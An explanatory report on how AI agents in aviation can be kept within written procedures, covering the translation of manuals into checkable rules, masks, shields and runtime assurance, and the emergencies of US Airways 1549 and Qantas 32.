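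In a trial with 11 people, those using PRIDE by hand took about half as long on average as those using a copy of the station's existing displays. Nobody using PRIDE sent a wrong command, while all but one of the others did. People did all the work in both groups, so the trial did not test automation. The main difference was that PRIDE put live data and command buttons beside each instruction. A later study with 27 people compared manual and automated use, and its preliminary results showed that automation reduced time and workload without reducing awareness of the situation. Both studies were small, and PRIDE's developers took part in them.

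PRL also left out rules that apply across procedures, such as the flight rule that the station should not fire its thrusters during a spacewalk. Kortenkamp and colleagues note that NASA kept such rules in ordinary prose, so software could not check a procedure against them. Two procedures can each be correct and still conflict, as Pan Am's two instructions about flaps did.

### Deriving checks from a manual

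Encoding a procedure by hand is slow and can introduce mistakes. *AeroCopilotBench* traces each rule to a clause in the handbook and tests every task with two programs. A program that does nothing must score zero, and one that follows a reference solution must reach every goal without breaking a safety constraint. These tests can catch a task that is impossible or already solved at the start, but they could miss a forgotten safety constraint, because the reference solution would pass without it.

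*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for most of the translation and a second description of the manual to find omissions. The model reads part of a manual, creates a task, and writes a set of checks on the sequence of software commands that an agent may issue. Separately, it writes a "world model", which lists the preconditions and effects of each command. Z3 is a solver, a program that either finds values that make a set of logical formulas true or proves that none exist. *MANTRA* uses it to search for runs on which the checks and the world model conflict.

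One example comes from an office purchasing manual. An early set of checks required the agent to look up whether a monitor was in stock and to assign a warehouse worker to fetch it, but did not specify the order. In the world model, the stock check had to come first. Z3 found a run that assigned the worker first, which passed the checks but violated the world model, and the system added the missing order. The same search could find a missing order in the checks for an electrical fire if they required the agent to put out the fire and open the vents without specifying which came first.

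MANTRA also searches for checks that are too strict. For each check, Z3 looks for a run that satisfies the world model and every other check but fails that one. If the world model and a check disagree, either could be wrong, so a language model compares both with the manual and proposes a repair. People can review the cases that remain unresolved.

The "after" and "follows" operators used in the checks differ in much the same way as the two kinds of "until". With "after", a command must come after another if it occurs at all, so an agent that never opens the vents passes. With "follows", both commands must occur, so the same agent fails. If a translator uses "follows" where the procedure means "after", a rule that only limits when the vents may be opened becomes a requirement to open them.

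Anand and colleagues produced 285 tasks from six manuals. The longest was a cabin safety manual of 16,644 words, from which they kept only 43 of 164 generated tasks. Length alone does not explain the low yield, because they kept only 47 of 162 from a 1,338-word video game guide. The researchers inspected the tasks that passed automatically and found none in which the language model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the world model. This is reassuring, but the same model wrote both, so a shared misreading is still the error the method is least able to catch.

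The solver also examined only runs of up to 16 commands, because longer ones took much more time. This was enough for most of the researchers' tasks but not for the fire procedure, because the steps before the fire check need at least 16 commands when written out switch by switch. If the checks required the whole procedure, no run within the limit could pass them. Under the published formulas, Z3 would then report no conflict because it had no runs to compare. The researchers do not claim that MANTRA certifies compliance with the original manual.

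### What the translation loses

Even a consistent set of rules can leave out part of the manual's meaning. Under the handbook's procedure, the pilot opens the vents "when sure" that the fire is completely out. A formula that uses the condition "fire out" replaces the pilot's confidence with a fact about the aircraft, so an agent that opened the vents without checking would pass if the fire happened to be out. To preserve the meaning, the formula would need a condition such as "someone has confirmed that the fire is out", and a designer would have to decide what counts as confirmation, which might be one clear reading or a minute without smoke.

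Other phrases are just as hard to define. Cessna tells pilots in several places to land "as soon as practical", which depends on the weather, the terrain and what else has failed. After an engine failure, the pilot should reach the best gliding speed as quickly as possible. *AeroCopilotBench* turns this into a requirement to set that speed within the first few actions. A program can check this easily, but because the requirement counts actions instead of seconds, a model could deliberate for a minute before its first action and still pass. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of telling a pilot to land where it is "not too bumpy". A person can judge this by looking, but software needs a definition of "bumpy" and a sensor to measure it.

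Procedures also often leave out the purpose of a step. Kortenkamp and colleagues point out that an instruction to verify a temperature of 100 degrees usually implies that the reader should correct the temperature if it is wrong. PRL has separate instructions for checking and correcting. "Verify" only checks the value, while "ensure" also sends a command to correct it. Missing purposes are a harder problem when procedures conflict. The 172S fire procedure calls for closing the vents, but the procedure for a high carbon monoxide warning calls for opening them, along with the windows. Smouldering insulation could plausibly call for both procedures. An agent given only the required vent positions can't resolve the conflict. If the procedures also explain that fresh air clears the gas but may feed the fire, the agent can at least weigh those effects.

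Some conditions are clear, but the software can't detect them. A model can read an electrical fire warning in the simulator, but in the real aircraft, according to Cessna, the first sign of an electrical fire is usually the smell of burning insulation. NASA's software handled this kind of gap by asking a person, which works only when someone is on board to answer. Schreckenghost and colleagues give "do you smell smoke" as an example of a question the software might ask the crew.

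The simulator leaves out a difficulty in the fire procedure, whose opening steps switch off the standby battery and the master switch. Cessna warns pilots preparing for a forced landing that turning these off too early disables all of the aircraft's electrical systems. A warning light powered by the aircraft would therefore be dark when the agent had to check it, whether or not the fire was out. A real installation would need a smoke or heat sensor with its own battery. The agent would also need its own battery, because it would otherwise lose power before reaching step 3.

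## Keeping an agent within the procedure

An agent can still break a rule that a program can check. To enforce the rule, designers can limit the agent's options before it chooses, replace a choice it has made, or take control from it in flight. The table lists five methods, which designers can combine.

| Method | What goes in | What the system checks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved manoeuvres | The present state and a library of manoeuvres | Whether a plan built from the library stays safe in simulation | A complete plan or a fallback |
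| Action masking | The present state and the full list of actions | Which actions the rules forbid at this moment | A shorter list for the agent to choose from |
| Shield | The present state and the agent's chosen action | Whether that action would break a limit | The same action or a safer one |
| Runtime assurance | Sensor data and sometimes the agent's commands | Whether the aircraft is getting too close to a limit | Commands from the agent or from a simpler, verified controller |
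| Human authorisation | The proposed action and the information needed to judge it | Whether a person agrees | The action or a refusal |

### Mallard: plans from approved manoeuvres

If an air traffic controller sets headings in steps of 5 degrees and can choose from 20 flight levels (standard cruising altitudes), there are 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for two. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe a program called Mallard that avoids searching most of these combinations by building its plans from manoeuvres that controllers already use. The researchers work at the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, a UK air traffic control company.

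Mallard is designed for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed, GPS-guided lanes. The lanes on either side of a route are 7 nautical miles apart, and each aircraft should stay within 1 nautical mile of its lane. Two aircraft that drift towards each other within this limit are therefore still at least 5 nautical miles apart.

The agent first plans an efficient route for each aircraft as if there were no other traffic. Each planned action has three parts:

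P = ⟨trigger, instruction, completion⟩

Mallard issues the instruction when the trigger condition holds, then checks for the completion condition. For example, it may tell an aircraft to rejoin its route once it is more than 5 nautical miles to the side of another. Because the trigger is a position instead of a clock time, the plan still works if wind delays one of the aircraft.

Every few seconds, Mallard simulates the plans up to an hour ahead in a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the airspace. It varies the wind and the pilots' response times, and tests whether the aircraft would stay apart if they lost radio contact for 15 minutes.

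If two aircraft would meet head-on at the same level, Mallard looks up a ranked list of manoeuvres for that kind of conflict. It might first try moving both to parallel lanes, then making one descend, then making one climb. It replaces only the part of each plan that causes the conflict and simulates the whole sector again, because the change may create a conflict with a third aircraft. If it does, Mallard tries to repair the new conflict, and if that fails, it goes back and tries the next manoeuvre. After moving an aircraft right, Mallard can't move that aircraft back left until the original danger has passed, because the search could otherwise alternate between two incompatible repairs.

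Mallard makes up to three successive repairs and accepts the first plan that has no conflicts. With five manoeuvres to try for each conflict, it would simulate at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 plans. The limit keeps the search short, but under the published algorithm Mallard could not resolve four unrelated conflicts that each needed a repair, even if the first manoeuvre worked every time. The researchers chose the limit during testing and say it could be higher.

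When the search fails, Mallard alerts the human controllers and sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels. The researchers count this outcome as a failure in their tests, and the published algorithm does not show Mallard simulating the fallback before using it.

Testing is still early. UK controllers and instructors walked through example scenarios and said that Mallard's logic broadly matched their own reasoning. In a few training scenarios, Mallard found conflicts and resolved them without creating new ones, but the researchers give no success rates. They also ran these scenarios in the same digital twin that Mallard uses to check its plans, so an error in the twin, such as a wrong climb rate, could go unnoticed. Mallard can't invent a manoeuvre, and if severe weather closed the usual lanes, its designers would return control to people or other tools.

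An agent with a small set of actions can still perform well. Carvell (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained an agent on five small heading or level changes and combined bursts of them into ordinary clearances. On routes flown in the same simulator, it did about as well as an agent with 37 actions. But the set has to include the actions the situation requires. The agent in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) can only advise aircraft to slow down, speed up or hold their speed. If that isn't enough, a separate onboard collision-avoidance system has to order a climb or descent.

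### Removing forbidden actions

Action masking removes forbidden actions just before the agent chooses. Many learned agents give each possible action a score, z, and convert the scores into probabilities:

probability of action i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^z over all actions)

Suppose an agent facing an electrical fire gives a score of 2 to opening the vents, 1 to using the extinguisher and 0 to switching off the avionics. These scores give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A mask replaces the score for the vents with a very large negative number, which makes the probability of opening them almost zero. The other two probabilities rise to about 73 and 27 percent. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) uses the same calculation to keep a factory scheduler from making impossible assignments.

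As long as the mask has correct information about the fire, the agent can't open the vents, however strongly it favours doing so. If a detector wrongly indicates that the fire is out, the mask allows this dangerous action again.

A mask can also fail if it checks only the next action. Each step of a descent into a narrow valley may be permissible until the aircraft no longer has room to turn or climb. To prevent this, designers can calculate the states from which the aircraft can still recover, and mask any action that would take it outside them. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) describes a mask of this kind. In one simulated run, the aircraft started with its flight path at an unsafe angle, and the agent brought it back within limits and kept it there. The run demonstrates the method but is little evidence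 of how reliable it is.

### Replacing an unsafe choice

A shield lets the agent choose an action, predicts the result, and replaces the action if it would break a limit. The replacement may be the closest safe action or a fixed fallback. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, has drones hover and stop transmitting when the shield predicts a violation such as a collision, which reduces the amount of data they can carry. An aeroplane can't hover, so its shield needs a fallback that keeps it flying.

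*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of shields in an F-16 simulation. A learned agent controlled the throttle, and the rule required the airspeed to stay close to a target during the last seconds of each run. A simple shield limited how fast the throttle could change. A "conformal" shield predicted the next airspeed, added a margin based on past prediction errors, and searched for a throttle setting that would satisfy the rule even in the worst case within that margin.

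| | No shield | Simple shield | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the rule, normal conditions | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Runs that met the rule, strong disturbances | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Time to settle at a new speed, normal conditions | 2.3 s | 4.7 s | 6.3 s |

In normal conditions, the shields had no breaches to prevent and made the aircraft take two to three times as long to settle at a new speed. They helped under strong disturbances, which included sensor noise, delays and a different model of the aircraft's aerodynamics. With only 20 runs each, the difference between the two shields could be chance. The conformal shield's 95 percent success rate in the experiment is not guaranteed, because the researchers designed its margin to cover only 70 percent of prediction errors and calibrated it in normal conditions.

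*Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a larger effect on safety in drone trials. A learned agent flew 36 missions without a shield and crashed in 27. With a revised shield, it crashed in nine, and successful missions rose from seven to 20. Missions that ended with neither a crash nor a success rose from two to seven, so part of the gain came from turning crashes into less serious failures. The shield was flying the drone in seven of the nine remaining crashes, and two missions succeeded only without it. The developers had revised the shield using these same missions, so the figures are probably better evidence of how it can fail than of how well it would work elsewhere.

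Even a mathematical proof that a shield works depends on assumptions about the shield's environment. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) gives a collision-avoidance example in which the shield must keep two aircraft at least 200 m apart during an encounter. The specification assumes limits on how fast the other aircraft can climb or descend and how quickly it can change that rate, so the proof does not cover an aircraft that exceeds those limits.

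### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers may not be able to verify everything a learned agent might do, but they can verify a much simpler controller and a runtime monitor that triggers the switch to it. The simple controller only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the mission. This approach is called runtime assurance, and Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to the "simplex" architecture that control researchers proposed in 1998.

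The standards organisation ASTM International sets out a design, mainly for uncrewed aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. Parts of the standard may also suit crewed aircraft. In the design, four verified components surround a "complex function", which is a part that engineers have not verified to aviation standards, such as a learned agent. An input manager checks the incoming data, and a safety monitor watches the aircraft, the agent's commands or both. A switch sends commands from only one source to the aircraft at a time, and a recovery function supplies the backup commands.

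The standard also distinguishes between the limit that the aircraft must not cross and a trigger threshold set inside it. The agent keeps control while the aircraft stays within the threshold. When the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor switches to the recovery function, which may bring the aircraft back within the threshold so that the agent can resume control. If the recovery function can't do that, it may still keep the aircraft safe between the threshold and the limit. If the aircraft crosses the limit, the runtime assurance system has failed.

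The protection extends only to conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work:

protected conditions = monitor coverage ∩ recovery coverage

For example, a monitor might work at any height while the recovery manoeuvre needs at least 500 feet, so below that height the system could detect a problem but not correct it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, say that designers must fill such gaps or prohibit operation there. An aircraft that has to land would need another recovery function close to the ground, such as a verified automatic go-around.

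With runtime assurance, the monitor, switch and recovery function still have to be certified to the level of assurance that the agent's job requires. But they can be much simpler than the agent, and designers may be able to update the agent later without recertifying as much of the aircraft.

### How early the takeover must begin

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 m/s towards a floor that it must not cross. The monitor takes 1 second to detect the problem, and the aircraft then needs 60 m to level off:

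margin = 20 m/s × 1 s + 60 m = 80 m

The takeover therefore has to begin at least 80 m above the floor. If it began only 70 m above, the aircraft would sink 10 m below the floor even if the monitor and recovery manoeuvre both worked as designed.

This calculation assumes that the designers know each number exactly. If detection could take 2 seconds, a heavily loaded aircraft could need 75 m to level off, and the altimeter could read 15 m too high, they would need a larger margin:

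margin = 20 m/s × 2 s + 75 m + 15 m = 130 m

If the agent has a 200 m band above the floor to work in and descends at this rate, these uncertainties reduce the usable part of the band from 120 m to 70 m. Better sensors or a faster monitor would recover some of the lost 50 m without making the aircraft less safe.

A threshold that changes with the rate of descent also helps. If the recovery manoeuvre slows the descent at a constant rate, the distance needed to level off grows with the square of the descent speed. At 10 m/s, the aircraft needs only 15 m to level off, and the original 80 m margin falls to 25 m. A fixed threshold would always have to allow for the fastest descent. ASTM allows either kind but warns that a changing threshold may be imprecise and need its own safety margin. Designers must also allow time for choosing a recovery function and starting it.

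### Guardrails on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a runtime assurance system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. During five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, standing in for an agent that makes bad choices.

Their system, Guardrails, does not switch abruptly. It blends the pilot's command with one from a backup manoeuvre, a level turn:

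command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre is still safe. Guardrails sets λ by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and measuring how close it would come to a limit. If the pilot commands 3 g, the backup command is 1 g and λ is 0.75, the aircraft is commanded to 1.5 g.

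The researchers report success at all 14 test points. In the altitude test, for example, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. But the g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the commands within those limits, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model assumed. The researchers say a wider margin or a better model would prevent the overshoot.

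Guardrails also began to intervene fairly far from the floor, and the aircraft bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A stronger response would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less control. The flights are good evidence that the method can work on a full-size aircraft, though Singletary heads a company that develops such safety systems. The flights don't show how the method would perform with an AI agent, whose mistakes might last longer or follow a different pattern.

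### Asking a person to authorise each action

Merlin's Caravan and the PRIDE software can already wait for a person's approval before acting. Mallard's designers propose that controllers review its clearances before issuing them. The display would show the planned paths and any conflicts, with the detailed reasoning available only on request. This should save time, but a controller might approve a safe plan without noticing that Mallard had rejected a better one.

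A person who checks the agent's actions can recognise a bad one that no rule covers. The check is less useful when the person has only the agent's account of the situation, because an error in that account could make the wrong action look right. Checking also takes time. An aircraft descending at 20 m/s loses 80 m in four seconds, so a pilot who took that long to approve a level-off would use up the whole margin from the first example. Designers need to decide what the aircraft will do if nobody answers. Holding altitude might be a reasonable default in cruise, but not in a descent to thicker air after the cabin has lost pressure.

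Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that present safety methods rely on automation handing authority to a human when there is a safety problem. This reliance becomes harder to justify as crews shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot with two backups. A verified recovery function acts first, and the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. An aircraft with nobody on board would need another backup or a pilot on the ground with a reliable link.

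### When the limits cause trouble

A monitor that checks the aircraft ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000, it interrupts the agent between three and four times an hour. Some of those interruptions will block correct actions, and each carries the small risk of an unnecessary manoeuvre. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent "chattering", or rapid switching between the agent and the recovery function. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms and task success together, because a system that keeps stopping unnecessarily has not solved the conflict between safety and usefulness.

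Limits can also rule out every action. For example, a mask that enforced both the fire and the carbon monoxide procedures for the Cessna 172S would leave no permitted position for the vents. Designers can provide a fallback. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that switches to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, when no safe lane change remains. Beirami and Islam's conformal shield picks the throttle setting that comes closest to meeting the rule. But the closest option is much harder to define for a choice between feeding a fire and breathing carbon monoxide than it is for an airspeed.

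Stricter enforcement does not correct a faulty rule. An interlock with the same trigger as Pan Am 799's flap warning would also have allowed the takeoff. A rule can also be too restrictive. A minimum altitude that makes sense in cruise could stop an agent from gliding to a field after an engine failure.

The rule may also be correct but the data wrong. ASTM requires the input manager to check that readings are plausible and agree with each other. A compass reading of 400 degrees is invalid. A reading of 90 degrees is plausible even if the aircraft is flying west, so the system can detect that error only by comparing the reading with another source, such as GPS. If the agent and its monitor both rely on one faulty sensor, the monitor may approve the mistake it should catch.

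### Training an agent to comply

Designers can also train an agent to prefer compliance, usually by penalising breaches. This makes a breach less likely but not impossible. Suppose a trained agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step and the steps are independent. Over a 14-step procedure, the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 percent

A correct mask reduces the chance that the agent takes a masked action to practically zero, whatever policy the agent has learned.

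*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that discouraging an action during training where it is invalid can also make an agent less likely to choose it where it is valid, because the same parts of the network affect its choices in both situations. For example, an agent penalised for opening the vents during a fire might be less likely to open them once the fire was out.

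*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) notes that a mask removes the need to penalise invalid actions. But an agent trained behind a mask may never learn the rule the mask enforces. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking* explains that training does not directly change the score of an action the mask has removed. If someone later switched off the mask, or a faulty sensor disabled it, the agent might open the vents in a fire.

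The two methods therefore work better together. A mask or shield can enforce limits that designers can define and measure, while training can also influence matters that are hard to write as a rule, such as how urgently to act. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed agent. Even with a shield that stops 99 percent of attempted breaches, an agent that attempts one on every flight will commit one about every 100 flights. If the agent attempts one only every 1,000 flights, it will commit one about every 100,000 flights. The real improvement from better training may be smaller, because the shield may also handle badly the rare situations that mislead a well-trained agent.

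## What the agent still has to decide, and when the procedure does not fit

An agent can follow every rule and still work through the wrong checklist. Masks, shields and training help it stay within a procedure, but it has to choose that procedure based on a diagnosis and make further decisions while carrying it out.

Airbus airliners already automate part of this work with monitoring software called ECAM, which detects many failures, warns the crew and displays a procedure for each. It can't sense every failure, so crews also carry a book of printed checklists. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the US Airways book listed six situations, including the loss of both engines, in which pilots had to use a printed checklist instead of the actions on the screen. An agent that took its procedures only from the screen would have chosen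 the wrong procedure in all six.

The printed checklist for losing both engines branched on whether any fuel remained, which a crew can usually read from a gauge. A step a few lines later required the crew to determine a landing strategy. This could mean choosing between a runway and a river, which the crew had to decide for themselves.

When several systems fail at once, the procedures also need an order of priority. *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), a report by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, describes how the A380 ranks them. ECAM, the aircraft's monitoring system, shows the most urgent procedure first, and the crew completes it before starting the next. If a more urgent failure appears, its procedure interrupts the one in progress. If a message disappears while the crew is dealing with it, they can treat the fault as over and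 stop the procedure.

An agent could easily follow these rules, but programmers fixed the ranking before the flight. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools II* (Burian, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) describes an aid that would rank tasks according to the situation. The paper lists 11 kinds of constraint the aid should consider, including the time left, the pilots' workload, the state of the aircraft and whether people on board can still breathe and function. When time is very short, the aid might suggest which tasks to drop, or take over tasks chosen in advance. The paper does not resolve how the aid could reorder its list without making pilots lose their place. An agent that carries out the steps itself would have a related problem, because an interruption may undo conditions its earlier steps established.

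Knowing when to stop can be just as hard. The US Airways checklist allowed crews to repeat some engine start attempts until one worked. The NTSB warns that pilots can become "stuck" in such a checklist and carry out steps that no longer make sense. One remedy is a gate, such as an instruction to skip to step 27 if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. But designers can only write gates for situations they foresee, and Airbus had not considered a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

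### US Airways 1549: a checklist for a higher aircraft

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It climbed to about 3,060 feet before descending. Airbus had designed the checklist for dual engine failure for use above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their flying time at high altitude.

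The times below come from the NTSB's reconstruction:

| Time after the bird strike | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 s | The captain said he was starting the auxiliary power unit |
| 12 s | He took over the controls from the first officer |
| 17 s | He called for the checklist |
| 39 s | The first officer began reading it |
| 1 min 49 s | The first officer reached the step for engines that had not restarted after 30 seconds |
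| 2 min 33 s | He reported no restart, and the captain called for the flaps |
| 3 min 32 s | The aircraft landed on the Hudson River |

The auxiliary power unit is a small engine that can supply electricity when the main engines can't. Starting it was the 11th of 15 steps in the restart section of the checklist, and the crew got only as far as the ninth. The captain had started it early, which kept the aircraft's electrical power on and the flight controls in a mode that protects against a stall. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome, and that the crew would not have started the unit if they had followed the checklist's order.

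Several other steps didn't fit either. One restart method, letting the airflow turn the engines, required 300 knots, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The checklist called for setting the aircraft up for a water landing before 3,000 feet, only about 60 feet below its highest point. According to the checklist, the flaps would not extend, but the hydraulic systems were still working and the crew extended them.

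The first officer spent about 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines. This could not have worked, because the fuel was still burning and the engines had internal mechanical damage. The crew had no way to know this. According to the NTSB, no commercially available engine at the time could identify the type of damage and recommend what to do. An agent reading the same instruments would probably have tried to restart them too.

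The checklist was long partly because Airbus had tried to make it easier to use. Crews had complained that switching between procedures was hard, so in 2005 Airbus moved the steps for a water landing into the engine checklist. The combined checklist ran to three pages, and the crew of Flight 1549 never reached the part about landing on water.

They could have used one part they missed, which gave the best gliding speed. The captain thought he had held that speed until he prepared to land, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft was slower for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet it was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. The low speed contributed to the hard touchdown and the damage to the fuselage. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The captain's judgment about where to land was excellent, but an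 agent could plausibly have held the speed better while he decided.

An agent might also have had more choice about where to land. In simulator tests after the accident, pilots who turned back to an airport immediately reached a runway in eight of 15 attempts. Only one attempt included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and it failed. An agent that decided within a second or two would have avoided most of that delay, but it would have had to know at once that the thrust was not coming back. Even so, seven of the 15 immediate turns failed, and a direct return to LaGuardia meant crossing Manhattan.

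### Qantas 32: fifty minutes of messages

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of a Qantas Airbus A380 as it climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore with 469 people on board. The debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems, and ECAM began displaying one message after another.

The first message was about an overheating turbine. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that time, a fire warning appeared for a second or two. ECAM then returned to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second count. The crew then shut down the engine and tried to discharge its fire extinguishers, but got no confirmation that this had worked. They repeated the steps with the same result and continued with the rest of the procedure.

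Unlike the crew over New York, they had time. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle near Singapore while they worked through the messages. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes, and the crew repeatedly reviewed the decision to stay in the air.

At one point, the crew doubted the ECAM messages because they reported faults in the "yellow" hydraulic system, while the visible damage was on the side with the "green" system. They discussed it and agreed to deal with the messages as they appeared. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had matched a real condition in the aircraft. Following the procedures kept the crew from acting on a reasonable but mistaken suspicion.

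They were more selective about fuel. After several fuel system messages, they chose not to move any more fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the system was intact. The second officer had gone into the cabin to inspect the damage, where another Qantas pilot, travelling as a passenger, pointed out that the tail camera picture showed fuel leaking from the left wing. The second officer then saw the leak himself from the lower deck. An agent connected only to the aircraft's fuel sensors would have missed this evidence.

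The crew also struggled to get a result from the landing-distance program because they had to enter so many faults. The ATSB found that the program's method was too conservative and could fail to produce a valid distance even when the aircraft was light enough to land normally. The crew eventually calculated that the runway was long enough, tested how the aircraft handled, and landed about an hour and 45 minutes after the engine failed, stopping about 150 metres from the end. An agent that treated the missing result as proof that it could not land might have stayed in the air with a leaking wing.

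The ATSB concluded that the crew had managed the emergency according to standard procedures. Five pilots were in the cockpit of an aircraft designed to be flown by two, which made it easier to gather information. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, but might have taken longer to land or dropped less important tasks.

### Rules to follow or resources for judgment

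The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasts two models of procedures in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003). In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a task, and safety comes from following it. Under this model, an organisation should teach its procedures well and make sure people comply. In the second, a procedure is a resource for action that can't guarantee safety by itself, because people need skill to judge when and how to adapt it to the situation. Under the second model, an organisation should try to understand why practice differs from the written procedure before trying to remove the difference.

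The best argument for the rule model is that a crew in an emergency has less time and information than the people who wrote the procedure, so it is badly placed to judge whether the procedure fits. To the crew, a mistaken belief that the case is exceptional feels the same as a correct one. The Qantas crew's doubts about the hydraulic messages show how such a belief can arise, and the TransAsia crew skipped a procedure that did fit.

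The resource model is strongest when following the rules would use up the time needed to survive. On Swissair Flight 111 in 1998, the crew noticed what seemed to be a minor smell of smoke, and a severe fire followed. The NTSB notes that the checklist they tried to use would have taken about 20 to 30 minutes. The aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire, so they might not have finished the checklist even if they had followed it perfectly. Dekker also points out that people can be blamed for failing to adapt if they follow a procedure that doesn't fit, or for deviating if they adapt it and the adaptation fails.

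Famous cases can't show how often adaptation works, because people remember the spectacular successes and failures. Outside aviation, an unconfirmed figure attributed to Massaiu and Holmgren (2017) is that 67 percent of the adaptations crews made in nuclear control rooms had positive consequences. How much this figure should count depends on how many crews took part, who judged the consequences, whether following the procedure would have worked just as well, and whether the remaining adaptations were harmless or disastrous.

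The rule model is a better default for an agent because it makes the agent easier to test and easier for a pilot to predict. But the default depends on assumptions, such as enough height to finish the checklist, and the agent needs a way to detect when they are false. Flight 1549 and Swissair 111 both suggest that designers should write those assumptions as conditions that software can check. The captain of Flight 1549 could set aside the order of the steps because he understood what the auxiliary power unit was for, and a captain has legal power to depart from the rules in an emergency. Designers would have to give an agent both that kind of understanding and permission to depart from the procedure.

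### When requirements conflict

Sometimes an agent can recognise every relevant rule and still find no action that satisfies them all. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, classify these conflicts by cause. Their "constraints" include procedures, laws, social norms and the agent's own goals. They have three main categories:

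- Unsatisfiability means that the constraints themselves clash.
- Mutual exclusivity means that the constraints are compatible in principle, but no available action satisfies all of them in the present situation.
- Uncertainty means that missing knowledge causes the conflict or makes it worse.

The researchers' own examples are naval. The table applies their categories to flying:

| Category | Cause | Cockpit example |
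|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability | Two rules directly contradict each other | The fire procedure closes the vents and the carbon monoxide procedure opens them |
| Unsatisfiability | The rules protect values with no common measure | A night-time noise limit would delay the landing of a seriously ill passenger |
| Mutual exclusivity | There is not enough time | The crew can't finish the restart steps and also prepare fully for a water landing |
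| Mutual exclusivity | There is not enough space | The gap between a storm and a mountain is too narrow to stay the required distance from both |
| Mutual exclusivity | One action makes another impossible | Turning back to LaGuardia gives up the chance to reach the river |
| Uncertainty | The agent lacks a fact | Nobody knows whether the fuel system is intact |
| Uncertainty | The outcome depends on chance | A gust may or may not push the aircraft past its crosswind limit |

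The distinction is useful because different conflicts need different remedies. More information may resolve uncertainty about a fuel leak, but not the problem of a runway that is too short. If two rules contradict each other, designers can often find the contradiction and decide which rule takes priority before the aircraft flies. They can't work out every combination of weather, damage and traffic in advance, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on conflicts that arise from the situation.

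They propose a five-step process for conflicts that the designers did not anticipate. Applied to the fuel decision on Qantas 32, it might work like this:

1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on the usual rule. The agent notices that moving fuel to balance the aircraft may send it into a damaged tank.
2. Identify the type of conflict. The agent is missing a fact, namely whether the tanks and pipes are intact.
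3. Look for relevant information and judge its quality. The agent asks someone to inspect the wing and compares the answer with the fuel gauges.
4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one. It could transfer the fuel, leave it where it is and check the aircraft's handling, or land sooner.
5. Carry out the choice and monitor whether it resolves the conflict. If the imbalance makes the aircraft hard to control, the agent has to reconsider.

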